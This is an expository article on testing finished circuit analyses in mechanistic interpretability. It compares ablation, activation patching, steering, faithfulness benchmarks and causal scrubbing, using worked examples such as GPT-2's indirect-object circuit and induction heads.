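# Intervention tests of finished circuit analyses: what they catch and what they miss

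## How a circuit analysis is built, and why one would test only the end result

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that aims to explain what a neural network does by the computation inside it. One of its main products is the circuit analysis, which identifies the parts of a network responsible for one behaviour and describes what each part represents and how they work together. Building one takes several steps, and an analyst can make a mistake at any of them. Rechecking every step is slow, so researchers often rely on a test of the end result. They use the explanation to choose a change to make inside the network, then see whether the output changes as predicted. Passing this test is weaker evidence for an explanation if wrong explanations often pass too.

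### Components, activations, features and circuits

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, does arithmetic on them using weights fixed during training, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with the input.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Two kinds of component write to that list. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another; a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information at a single position. Writing means adding. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, the list after layer L is therefore the starting list plus everything the components have written so far:

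h_L = h_0 + (attention and MLP outputs of layers 1 to L)

This is why an analyst can talk about one component's contribution and remove it. Although the contributions are added together, they are not fully independent, because removing an early one also changes what later components compute.

Whole components are often too coarse to explain, and single neurons are also hard to explain because one neuron commonly responds to several unrelated concepts. Many analysts therefore work with features, which are directions in the space of activations that each stand for one concept, such as "Texas" or "a plural noun". As Barez and colleagues define it, a feature's strength must predict the presence of its concept, and the feature must also causally affect how the model expresses that concept. An analyst can partly check the first condition by reading texts that activate the feature, but checking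 the second requires an experiment.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components or features, and the connections between them, that carries out a behaviour. An *account* is the finished explanation of which parts matter, what each represents and how they connect to produce the behaviour.

### From network to account

Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and an analyst wants to know how.

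The analyst first splits the network into parts. Attention heads and MLPs are already separate parts of the network's design, but finding features requires training a second model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a *replacement model*, in which more readable units replace the MLPs and imitate their outputs. The largest version built for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. Small errors in one layer feed into the next and compound. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that make the two models' outputs match exactly, but the models may still reach that output in different ways.

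Next the analyst describes each part. For a feature, the analyst usually collects the texts on which it is most active and writes down what they have in common. If they mention Houston, the Alamo and the Rio Grande, the label might be "Texas". For an attention head, the analyst looks at which tokens the head draws information from.

Birardi and Paulo (2025) point out in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that labels of this kind do not show how features interact in a circuit. So the analyst traces the connections. To trace connections between components, the analyst disturbs the signal along one connection at a time and keeps the connection if the output changes. For the features of a replacement model, the analyst can compute the direct influences between them. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt.

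The raw diagram is unreadable. Ameisen and colleagues report that it can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Their default pruning settings remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. The analyst then groups features with similar meanings and writes a summary, such as that the model activates "Texas" on reading "Dallas", then combines "Texas" and "capital" to reach "Austin". The summary is the part of the analysis that most other people will read and rely on.

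Language models now do much of this work, starting with the labels. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes agents that propose a label, write test texts for it (some of them adversarial), measure the feature's activation on those texts and revise the label. A label passes once it is right on 80% of the test cases and the stated confidence reaches 85%.

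Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, also automated the grouping, using GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. Fully annotating a graph can take a researcher one to two hours, while GPT-5 mini's version cost between 3 and 61 cents. They tested it on graphs of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, answering 100 two-step questions like the Dallas one. In 97 of the 100 graphs, GPT-5 mini formed a group for the intermediate place, the state or country that the question leaves unnamed. It did worse on arithmetic, and its group labels were too coarse to capture structure that earlier research had found.

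Models also write descriptions of whole groups and circuits. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a model describe each group of features by what drives it and what it promotes, then scores the description by how well a model can predict the group's effects from it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small networks with known circuits, whose locations the agents were given. The best agent at labelling components chose the right role, out of five, for 79% of them. A different agent was best at describing the overall task and got 83% right. Barez and colleagues propose to leave people to set the scope, audit a sample of the machine-written explanations (5% is their example) and draw the conclusions.

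### Four ways for an account to be wrong

An *upstream error* is a mistake made at an earlier step and carried into the account. A hypothetical model that continues "The keys on the table" with "are" helps distinguish the kinds of error. According to the analyst's account, a feature detects that the subject is plural, an attention head carries that signal to the last word, and an MLP there raises the probability of "are" relative to "is".

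The account has a *missing part* if it leaves out something the network uses. Perhaps a second attention head reads the noun nearest to the verb and independently pushes towards "is" or "are", and the analyst pruned it because it had little effect on the sentences studied. Real examples are easy to find. GPT-5 mini formed no group for the intermediate place in three prompts. Patel and colleagues checked by hand and found that in two of them, the graph contained the relevant features but GPT-5 mini had missed them. In the third, the pruned graph contained none. Some omissions come from the method rather than a mistake. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues record what information attention heads move from token to token but not why the heads attend to those tokens, so a word that mattered only by directing attention would look unimportant.

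With a *wrong label*, the analyst has found a part that matters but misnamed what it represents. The feature labelled "plural subject" might respond to any noun that ends in "s", including "bus" and "glass". Published labels can be doubtful too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked an attention head that an earlier study had described as attending to the previous token. Across 150 text samples, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

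A *wrong connection* is an error about which part acts on which. An analysis can contain this error even when all its parts are real and all its labels are correct. Suppose the attention head in the imaginary model reads the noun directly and takes nothing from the plural feature. The same noun activates both the feature and the head, so both are active on every plural sentence, and the analyst has wrongly concluded that the feature drives the head.

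The remaining kind is a *claim wider than its evidence*. For example, an analyst might try fifty sentences of the form "The keys on the table" and conclude that the model tracks the grammatical subject. The account could be right in every detail for those fifty sentences, but the model might do something else in questions or in sentences with a long clause between subject and verb. This kind overlaps with wrong labels. Each feature description in Patel and colleagues is based on five example texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, so a description can fit all five texts and fail on a sixth.

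Errors accumulate across the steps of a circuit analysis. If each of five steps (splitting, describing, tracing, grouping and summarising) has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole account has a 0.9^5 ≈ 59% chance of being right.

The nine-in-ten success rate is illustrative, and the assumption that steps fail independently is the weaker of the two. Without independence, the chance of a fully correct account could be anywhere from 0.5, if no two steps ever failed together, to 0.9, if they always did. Barez and colleagues warn that a language model used to explain features can repeat its systematic mistakes across everything it analyses, which makes failures more likely to occur together. More accounts would then be fully correct, but a faulty one would have many faults, and a second check by the same model would probably miss them.

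However, a single step contains many judgements. The best agent in Khan and colleagues' study got 79% of component roles right. If that rate held independently for each component, all the roles would be right about 62% of the time in a two-component circuit and less than 10% of the time in a ten-component circuit. These figures don't include later errors in drawing connections or writing the summary.

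### Intervening on the network

Three operations do most of the work when researchers test an account by experiment.

*Ablation* removes a part's contribution. The experimenter runs the network on an input and replaces the part's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input (resampling ablation). In the imaginary model, ablating the plural feature should make "are" less likely after "The keys on the table".

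*Activation patching* copies a value from one run into another. The experimenter runs the network on "The key on the table", stores the activation of the part in question, then runs it on "The keys on the table" and substitutes the stored value at the same place. Everything after that point proceeds as normal. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, the effect of a part S on input x is

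s(S, x) = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced)

where M is a score that the experimenter computes from the output. A common choice is the lead of one candidate answer over another in the model's raw scores. If "are" leads "is" by 3 points in the normal run and trails it by 1 after the patch, the effect is 4. Ablation fits the same formula, with a different source for the replacement value.

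*Steering* means turning a feature up or down, or reversing it, while the network runs. Patel and colleagues steered the feature groups for the intermediate place. Setting a group's activation to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the activation raised it.

Analysts also use these operations during an analysis, mainly to trace connections. An *end-to-end intervention test* checks the finished account without re-examining the individual steps behind it. The experimenter uses the account to predict how changing a certain internal value should affect the output, makes that change in the original network, and compares the result with the prediction.

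### The case for testing only the end

The case for testing the end result is strongest where the analysis was indirect. Labels and connections read off a replacement model describe that model, and Ameisen and colleagues say it may use different mechanisms from the original. Reading the graph more carefully cannot show whether it does, but changing the original network and watching its response can at least reveal a mismatch.

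Researchers can also use the test without trusting the earlier steps or whoever performed them. The same experiment applies whether a label came from GPT-5 mini or an expert, and whether the analyst reached the account by patient work or a lucky guess. This becomes more attractive as models take over the labelling and grouping, since few people will want to audit hundreds of machine-written descriptions when a modest number of runs might show whether the account is right.

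The case for testing only the end result depends on the expectation that a wrong account will make wrong predictions. If a feature responds to a final "s" but is labelled "plural subject" in the account, the network should behave differently from the account on some input. For "The children on the bus", the account predicts that ablating the feature will weaken "are". This prediction fails because the feature was never active on "children", so ablating it leaves that word's contribution unchanged.

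But an experimenter who tests only "keys", "cats" and "books" will never see this. All of these plurals end in "s" and none of their singulars do, so the wrong account and the right one always predict the same result. A result that matches the prediction of a wrong account is a *false pass*.

A short calculation shows how much false passes matter. Start with the 59% chance that the account is right, and suppose, generously, that a right account always passes the test. Let f be the probability that a wrong one passes too. After a pass, the probability that the account is right is

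0.59 / (0.59 + 0.41 f)

How much a pass should raise confidence depends on f, how often a wrong account predicts correctly anyway. If f is 0.1, a pass raises confidence from 59% to 94%, and skipping the step-by-step checks seems reasonable. At f = 0.5, confidence rises only to 74%, and at f = 0.9 only to 62%, so the test provides almost no evidence. The value of f varies between tests because it depends on which of the four errors the account contains, what the experimenter does to the network and which inputs are chosen for the trial.

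## What ablation, patching and steering each verify

A circuit analysis implies several predictions about a network. If a part matters, removing it should damage the behaviour. If the circuit is the whole mechanism, removing everything else should leave the behaviour intact. If a feature represents a plural subject, amplifying it should make a plural verb more likely. Testing each prediction requires a different intervention, and a wrong analysis can pass one test and fail the others.

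### Removing a part

Ablating a part tests whether it is *necessary*, meaning that the network needs it to produce the behaviour on the inputs tried. In the imaginary model that continues "The keys on the table" with "are", ablating the plural feature should shrink the lead of "are" over "is" if the feature does what the account claims. If the lead stays the same, the account is probably wrong about that feature, although other components sometimes compensate for an ablated one.

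A successful prediction doesn't show that the account is complete. Suppose the analyst overlooked a second attention head that also pushes towards "are". Ablating the plural feature shrinks the lead of "are" over "is" whether or not that head exists, so this test can't reveal the omission. Ablating the whole circuit at once is a better test of completeness. If the account is complete, the model should lose its ability to choose between "is" and "are". Any ability that remains must come from something outside the account.

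An experimenter has to cut a connection to find out whether it is wrong. Ablating the plural feature changes everything that depends on it, so the effect could reach the output by any route. Blocking only the signal that the feature supposedly sends to the attention head is a more specific test. If the head instead reads the noun directly, blocking that signal will change nothing.

Wrong labels are harder to catch, because the choice of inputs matters as much as the intervention. Suppose a feature is labelled "plural subject", and its value from "The children in the garden" is patched into a run on "The child in the garden". The patch should push the model towards "are" if the label is right, and have no effect if the feature only responds to a final "s". Patching between "key" and "keys" could not distinguish these cases, because "keys" is plural and also ends in "s".

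### Keeping only the circuit

The opposite experiment leaves the circuit intact and ablates everything else. It tests whether the circuit is *sufficient* to produce the behaviour without the rest of the network. Researchers usually report the result as a faithfulness score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

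where m is the lead of one answer over another in the model's raw scores. N is the full network, C is the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. Suppose "are" leads "is" by 3 points in the full network, trails it by 1 with everything ablated, and leads by 2.2 with only the circuit intact. Then f = (2.2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of what the ablation took away. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full network. A score above 1 means that it favours the answer more strongly than the full network does.

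This test is meant to find missing parts. If the overlooked head supplied the other 20%, the shortfall suggests that something is missing. But two omitted parts with opposite effects can cancel out and leave f near 1.

The labels do not appear in the formula, so an analyst could rename "plural subject" as "ends in s", or anything else, without changing f. Connections matter only if the experimenter also ablates the connections that the account leaves out. Ablating only whole components leaves all the connections among the surviving components in place, including those that the account denies.

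One can also test sufficiency by running the network on an altered input, patching in the circuit's values from the original run, and checking whether this restores the original answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the restored signal can travel through connections outside the circuit. An account can therefore pass this test even if it omits a component that carries the signal part of the way. Ablating everything outside the circuit during a normal run blocks those connections.

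### Steering a feature

Steering tests whether changing a feature can move the output in the direction its label implies. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code while forcing almost all weights to zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections and makes circuits easier to read. They also trained one such sparse model alongside an ordinary, dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two.

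The researchers found a channel in the sparse model that distinguished single from double quotation marks. They gave the models a string that opened with a double quote, shifted the channel towards its value for a single quote, and used the bridge to carry the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. Shifting a second channel, which tracked whether a line of code should end in a colon, also changed the dense model's output as expected, though less steeply.

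These results support the labels, since steering a badly mislabelled channel would probably have changed something else. They are weaker evidence that the dense model normally relies on the same information in the same way. Gao and colleagues chose channels that seemed important in ablations, but they ran those ablations in the sparse model.

Steering a feature can change the output even if the feature normally doesn't affect it. Suppose the imaginary model has a feature for the pronoun "they", which promotes "are" whenever it is active but is inactive on "The keys on the table". An analyst mistakes it for the plural-subject feature and adds a fixed amount to its activation. "Are" becomes more likely, as the account predicts, even though the model doesn't normally use the feature on that sentence. Setting the feature to zero would expose the mistake, because its activation is already zero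 and the output wouldn't change. Doubling the activation, as Patel and colleagues did with their feature groups, would expose it for the same reason.

Steering also does little to reveal parts missing from the account, because a feature can move the output whether it is the only influence on the verb or one of twenty. None of the three interventions can show that a claim goes beyond its evidence unless the experimenter tests inputs the analyst didn't use to build the account.

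### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to test a finished circuit in several ways, and one of the earliest. It studies how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, completes sentences like "After Mary and John reached the shop, John gave some juice to". The right continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". In the paper's account, the circuit has three main steps: some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others direct attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. With supporting groups, the circuit contains 26 heads.

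To isolate the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all other heads with their averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which name to choose but keeps information those sentences share, such as that a name should come next. They then measured F, the average lead of the right name over the wrong one, and defined three criteria.

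*Faithfulness* requires the circuit C to perform like the full model M, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The full model's lead was 3.56 and the gap between the model and the circuit was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Unlike the MIB formula, this calculation does not subtract the score of a fully ablated network.

*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when the experimenter damages both in the same way. For every subset K of the circuit, the difference

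|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Wang and colleagues motivate this with a model that contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. An account that describes only the first is perfectly faithful. But remove the first circuit from both sides, and the account has nothing left while the model carries on with the second.

*Minimality* requires every component v in the circuit to contribute. For each v, there must be some set K of other components such that removing v makes a large difference once K has been removed. K is needed because circuits can be redundant. If there are two identical circuits, removing a component from one changes nothing until the other is removed.

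Completeness is the hardest of the three to check because it is a claim about every subset of the circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has 2^26 subsets, or about 67 million. One bad subset refutes completeness, but checking only some of the subsets can't prove it. To show minimality, the analyst needs only one suitable set for each component. Wang and colleagues found one for every head, though they accepted some heads that changed the result by only about 1% of the original lead.

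The results of Wang and colleagues' completeness test depended on how they chose the subsets of heads. Random subsets and whole groups of heads produced only small differences, which suggested that the circuit was complete. Then they built subsets one head at a time, always adding the head that increased the difference most. This produced a difference of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's lead. These subsets mixed heads from several groups, and they could not readily interpret them.

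They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads, which take over the copying when the main heads fail, and the heads that make the right name less likely. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, so it scored better on faithfulness than the fuller circuit, probably because the omitted heads partly offset each other. Testing random subsets was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, even though it had passed the faithfulness test.

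Wang and colleagues also used their account to predict a failure on new inputs. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. The prediction succeeded, but the heads that steer attention away from "John" now also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

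### Six circuits under stricter tests

An 87% score is hard to interpret without knowing what would count as failure. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) addresses this by turning the requirements into statistical tests with explicit pass marks.

The equivalence test runs the isolated circuit and the full model on the same inputs and counts how often each does better. If the two are equivalent, each should do better about half the time. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's performance is still statistically related to the full model's. If it is, something outside the circuit carries relevant information. The minimality test removes one connection at a time and compares the effect to removing a connection from a randomly added path, which presumably does nothing useful.

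Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from hand-written programs compiled into transformer weights, so the correct circuits were known. Two came from toy transformers: the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The other two, both in GPT-2 small, are the indirect-object circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

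| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

I would not read the failures as showing that the published circuits are fictions.

The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The equivalence test counts how often a circuit scores higher than the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that is always slightly worse than the model fails, while one that is far too strong on half the inputs and far too weak on the rest passes.

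Passing results also need caution. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the data show no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

Whether a circuit counts as minimal depends on how minimality is defined. Wang and colleagues found that every head in their circuit contributed, yet Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of that circuit's connections, and about 50% of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

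Shi and colleagues removed circuits by patching in values from an altered input. Removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit this way did more damage than removing the entire model. The effect disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. They concluded that damage after removal is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly with patched values, because the result is sensitive to quirks of the dataset.

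### How the score depends on the test

Miller and colleagues examined this sensitivity directly. They list six choices that an experimenter has to make:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components, single connections or whole paths from input to output
- what value to put in: zero, an average, noise or the value from another input
- whether to ablate at every token or only at the positions that the account specifies
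- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in an altered one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested published circuits. Wang and colleagues had described the indirect-object circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular tokens, but had obtained their 87% score by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, which matches that description more closely, the typical score rose to well over 100%, with an average close to 150%. This is a worse result, because the isolated circuit favours the right name far more strongly than the model it is meant to explain. Patching in values from individual sentences, rather than averages, lowered the scores.

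In its original test, the docstring circuit predicted the right variable name on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. That test ablated whole heads at every token, although the circuit was defined by specific connections and token positions. When Miller and colleagues limited the circuit to its specified positions, the score dropped sharply, which suggests that the network does significant work at other positions. A third circuit, for recalling which sport an athlete plays, fell to 0% when they ablated with values from prompts about athletes in other sports instead of averages. The original analysis was meant only to locate where the recall happens, so this result does not refute it.

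The score also depends on whether leads are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model's lead is 1 point on one prompt and 5 on another, while the circuit's is 2 and 4. Averaging the leads first gives 3 for both, a score of 100%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 200% and 80%, which average to 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores. Averages also hid wide variation between prompts, with the indirect-object circuit's score reaching tens of thousands of per cent on some. A circuit that matches the model on average may therefore describe what happens on very few individual sentences.

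Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a compiled program that computes what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. One connection in it carries only the position of each token. Setting that connection to zero destroys the position information, so by this test the connection belongs in the circuit. Patching in its value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so by this test it does not belong. Both results are correct because the two interventions test different things. Similarly, zero ablation of the indirect-object circuit tests for the components that make the model output a name at all, while replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences leaves those components' contribution in place.

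### Mean ablation in the weight-sparse models

Gao and colleagues had to make the same choice and explain it unusually openly in an appendix. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average activation over the training data. They also ran the reverse test, and ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

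Their averages come from the whole training set, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over closely matched sentences. The broader average preserves less task-specific information, so the circuit has to perform more of the task itself.

Gao and colleagues preferred this to patching because patching can overlook a part that the task requires if the paired prompts don't vary the information that part carries. In one task, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string to predict whether ".add" or "+=" should follow its name. The prompts in each pair differ only in how the variable is initialized. Different pairs use different variable names, but both prompts in a pair use the same one. Patching from one prompt to the other therefore leaves the name unchanged, and an account can omit the machinery that copies the name without losing any score. Gao and colleagues found it much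 easier to get good scores with patching, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying when they inspected them.

Mean ablation also has weaknesses. It can put the network in a state that no real input would produce, make measured performance unpredictable, or remove variation that the network depends on. Gao and colleagues reply that unnatural states should hurt a circuit more often than they help it, so a good score is unlikely to be an accident. This is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. The scores above 100% for the indirect-object circuit show that ablation can also raise a score, although they come from a different model and measure.

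Gao and colleagues say that their circuits do not meet the standard of causal scrubbing, which makes all the replacements that should not matter if an account is correct. They fall short in two ways. First, swapping two activation values that have the same meaning under the account should not affect performance. Gao and colleagues tested this by reducing each node to two values, which worked on some tasks but not others. Some nodes carry information in how strongly they activate, such as how deeply a list is nested. Second, an irrelevant node should be replaceable with *any* value it takes during training, but mean ablation tests only the average. In early experiments, this stricter condition was much harder to satisfy.

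Even in a model designed to be readable, a circuit can pass tests of both necessity and sufficiency and still fail a test of whether its parts have the meanings the account gives them.

### Current practice

*MIB* is meant to stop experimenters from choosing a convenient test. Mueller and colleagues fix the altered input for every example in advance, because that input largely defines the task. They also measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, so that nobody can pick the size that looks best.

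They then split faithfulness into two scores, because researchers had been using the word for two different goals. The first score is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, which is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The second is the area between that curve and 1, which is lower for circuits that behave like the model, including its mistakes. A circuit with f = 1.5 scores higher than a perfect match on the first measure, but on the second it is as bad as one with f = 0.5. The second score is the relevant one for checking an account of how a model works.

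The benchmark also partly guards against claims that go beyond their evidence. Researchers submit their circuits for scoring on a private test set, which for the indirect-object task contains names and objects absent from the public data. A circuit that explains the model's behavior only for familiar names should score worse there, but the test would not catch one that works only for this kind of sentence, because the task is the same.

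The benchmark tests labels in a separate track. Researchers claim that some feature of the network's activations carries a particular variable, and the benchmark checks whether patching that feature changes the output as changing the variable would. The best method used supervision to search for the variable. Features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into readable units without supervision, did no better than the raw dimensions of the activations, which is a reason to be cautious about accounts built on such features.

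## Causal scrubbing: testing the whole account at once

Ablation, patching and steering each test one piece of an account, and a circuit can pass all three even if the account mislabels its parts. *Causal scrubbing* tests the whole account at once. The experimenter works out which activation replacements should be harmless if the account is right, makes as many of them as possible in a single run, and checks whether the network still performs as well as before. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) because it wanted a test that follows mechanically from the account and depends less on researchers' judgement.

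### Two graphs and a correspondence

The experimenter first has to write the account as three objects:

- a graph G of the network's computation, in which each node is a calculation and each arrow shows where its result goes
- an interpretation graph I, whose nodes are the simpler steps that the analyst believes the network carries out
- a correspondence c, which assigns each node of I to a node of G

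Wherever I has an arrow between two nodes, G must have one between their partners. Any node of G without a partner is unimportant according to the account. The experimenter may redraw G, for example by splitting a large component into several terms, as long as the new graph gives the same output as the network on every input in the dataset.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a small network that reads three numbers, z1, z2 and z3, and predicts a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C read the numbers, and node D combines their results. According to the account, A checks whether z1 is greater than 3, B checks whether z2 is greater than 3, D checks whether at least one of these conditions is true, and C and z3 don't matter.

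For the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), this account permits the experimenter to copy A's activation from one run into the other, because the first number is greater than 3 in both and A should therefore carry the same information. It also permits copying D's activation, because the answer is "true" for both inputs. It does not permit copying B's activation, because B's check succeeds on 6 and fails on 0.

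The second kind covers whatever the account leaves out. C's activation can come from any input, and so can the values of z2 and z3 that A reads.

### Working backwards from the output

Causal scrubbing makes both kinds of replacement throughout the network, starting at the output and moving towards the input. Here is one run.

1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), whose label is "true". The experimenter will score the final prediction against this label.
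2. For D, draw a random input that agrees with the reference on D's check, say (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on A's check, say (9, 2, 1). For B, draw one that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on B's check, which fails, say (7, 3, 5). For C, draw any input, say (1, 1, 6).
4. A keeps the first number of its input, 9, and takes the other two from another random input, so it might run on (9, 4, 8). B keeps its second number, 3, and might run on (6, 3, 2).

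The network now computes A on (9, 4, 8), B on (6, 3, 2) and C on (1, 1, 6), and D combines the results. If the account is right, A's check succeeds, B's fails, and the network predicts "true". That is still the correct answer for (5, 6, 7), although no activation comes from a run on that input. The experimenter repeats the procedure for many reference inputs and averages the loss, a measure of prediction error.

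Suppose the account contains a wrong connection because B actually does nothing and C checks z2. The original network still gets every answer right. But scrubbing replaces C's activations with ones from random inputs, so on the reference input (1, 2, 9), where the answer is "false", C might run on (1, 6, 0) and push the network to "true".

If each number is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, then in 16% of cases neither of the first two exceeds 3, and a random C wrongly indicates success in 60% of those. In another 24% of cases, only the second exceeds 3, and a random C fails to detect this in 40% of those. The error rate therefore rises from zero to about 19% (9.6% + 9.6%).

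The account's labels determine which replacement inputs the test allows. If A is labeled "z1 is greater than 3" but actually checks whether z1 is greater than 6, the account would permit a swap between 5 and 8, and the swap could change the answer. But the test checks only whether the account sorts inputs into the right groups, and "z1 is at most 3" produces the same two groups as "z1 is greater than 3". An account that had the meaning of A backwards, with D adjusted to match, would therefore pass.

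Redwood Research takes replacement values from other inputs, rather than using zeros or averages, because a component can count as unimportant even if the network needs its values to stay in their usual range, as long as those values carry no information relevant to the task. Values taken from a random input stay in that range but lack the information. Using zeros can also hide a component's importance. Suppose a network has learned to use a backup whenever a certain component outputs zero. Zeroing the component activates the backup, so the component looks useless. A value from another input leaves the backup inactive and shows that the network depends on the component.

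### The parenthesis checker

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small three-layer transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". The account makes three claims. First, three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string opens with "(" and contains equal numbers of "(" and ")", and the third checks that no ")" comes before its partner. Second, the first two heads get their information from an earlier head that computes the proportion of opening parentheses. Third, the remaining head does its check position by position.

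The score is the *loss recovered*:

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

L_original is the network's normal loss, and L_scrubbed is its loss after scrubbing. L_shuffled is its loss when the experimenter shuffles the correct answers at random, so that they are unrelated to the predictions. A score of 100% means scrubbing left the average loss unchanged. The score can be negative or greater than 100%.

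| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| First and second | 88% |
| First and third | 84% |
| All three | 72% |

The score drops as the account becomes more specific, because each added claim permits more replacements. Testing the full account splices together up to 51 inputs in one run. The shortfalls of 12 and 16 points add up to the 28 points missing from the last row, so the two more detailed claims seem to contribute separate errors. Redwood Research concluded that the account misses some of the paths information takes, or describes some features imprecisely.

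The full account's score of 72% is lower than a model could get by ignoring its input. The original loss was 0.0003, the shuffled loss 4.30 and the scrubbed loss 1.22, which gives (4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003) ≈ 72%. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, a model that always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573 and score 87% by the same formula.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the account, because the scrubbed network is still very confident in its answers and this kind of loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Reducing its confidence would probably bring its loss well below 0.573. Even so, the example shows that loss recovered is not the fraction of the mechanism that the analyst has understood. Shuffling a confident network's answers produces a very high loss, which is easy to improve on, so a score of 87% can mean very little.

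### The induction account

The second case study concerns induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. After reading "Mr. Dursley" and later "Mrs. Durs", a model with induction heads will predict "ley". In the standard account, a previous-token head in the first layer records at "ley" that the token before it was "urs". In the second layer, the induction head at the second "urs" then finds the position after the first "urs" and copies its token.

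An attention head uses a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can attend to. It attends to positions whose keys match the query and copies their values. On the simple account, the queries and values depend only on the tokens themselves, and the keys depend only on the previous-token head.

The companion post *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this on a two-layer model with no MLPs, using text that ends in tokens after which induction tends to be useful. As a baseline, the experimenters ran only the induction heads on an unrelated text, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. They then measured how much of that 0.053 increase each account recovered. The parenthesis checker study used a different baseline, so the percentages from the two studies are not comparable.

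Testing one claim at a time recovered 90% for the values, 79% for the keys and 51% for the queries. Testing all three together recovered 35%. A researcher who had checked only the values would have thought the account was nearly right. Some of the researchers behind the original induction account, who knew these heads well, came fairly close when the experimenters asked them to guess the score.

The experimenters then revised the account four times:

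- They let the induction heads use the other first-layer heads too, but only through their average attention to the current and previous tokens. This raised the score to 62%.
- They let the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens, because the heads might respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match. This gave 76%.
- Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, which average attention describes badly. Leaving three such heads and the previous-token head completely intact gave 91%.
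- Finally, they returned to the 76% version and changed only how it formed the queries. They treated those three heads as if they attended to the current token alone, since every copy of a token supplies the same information in the first layer. This gave 86%.

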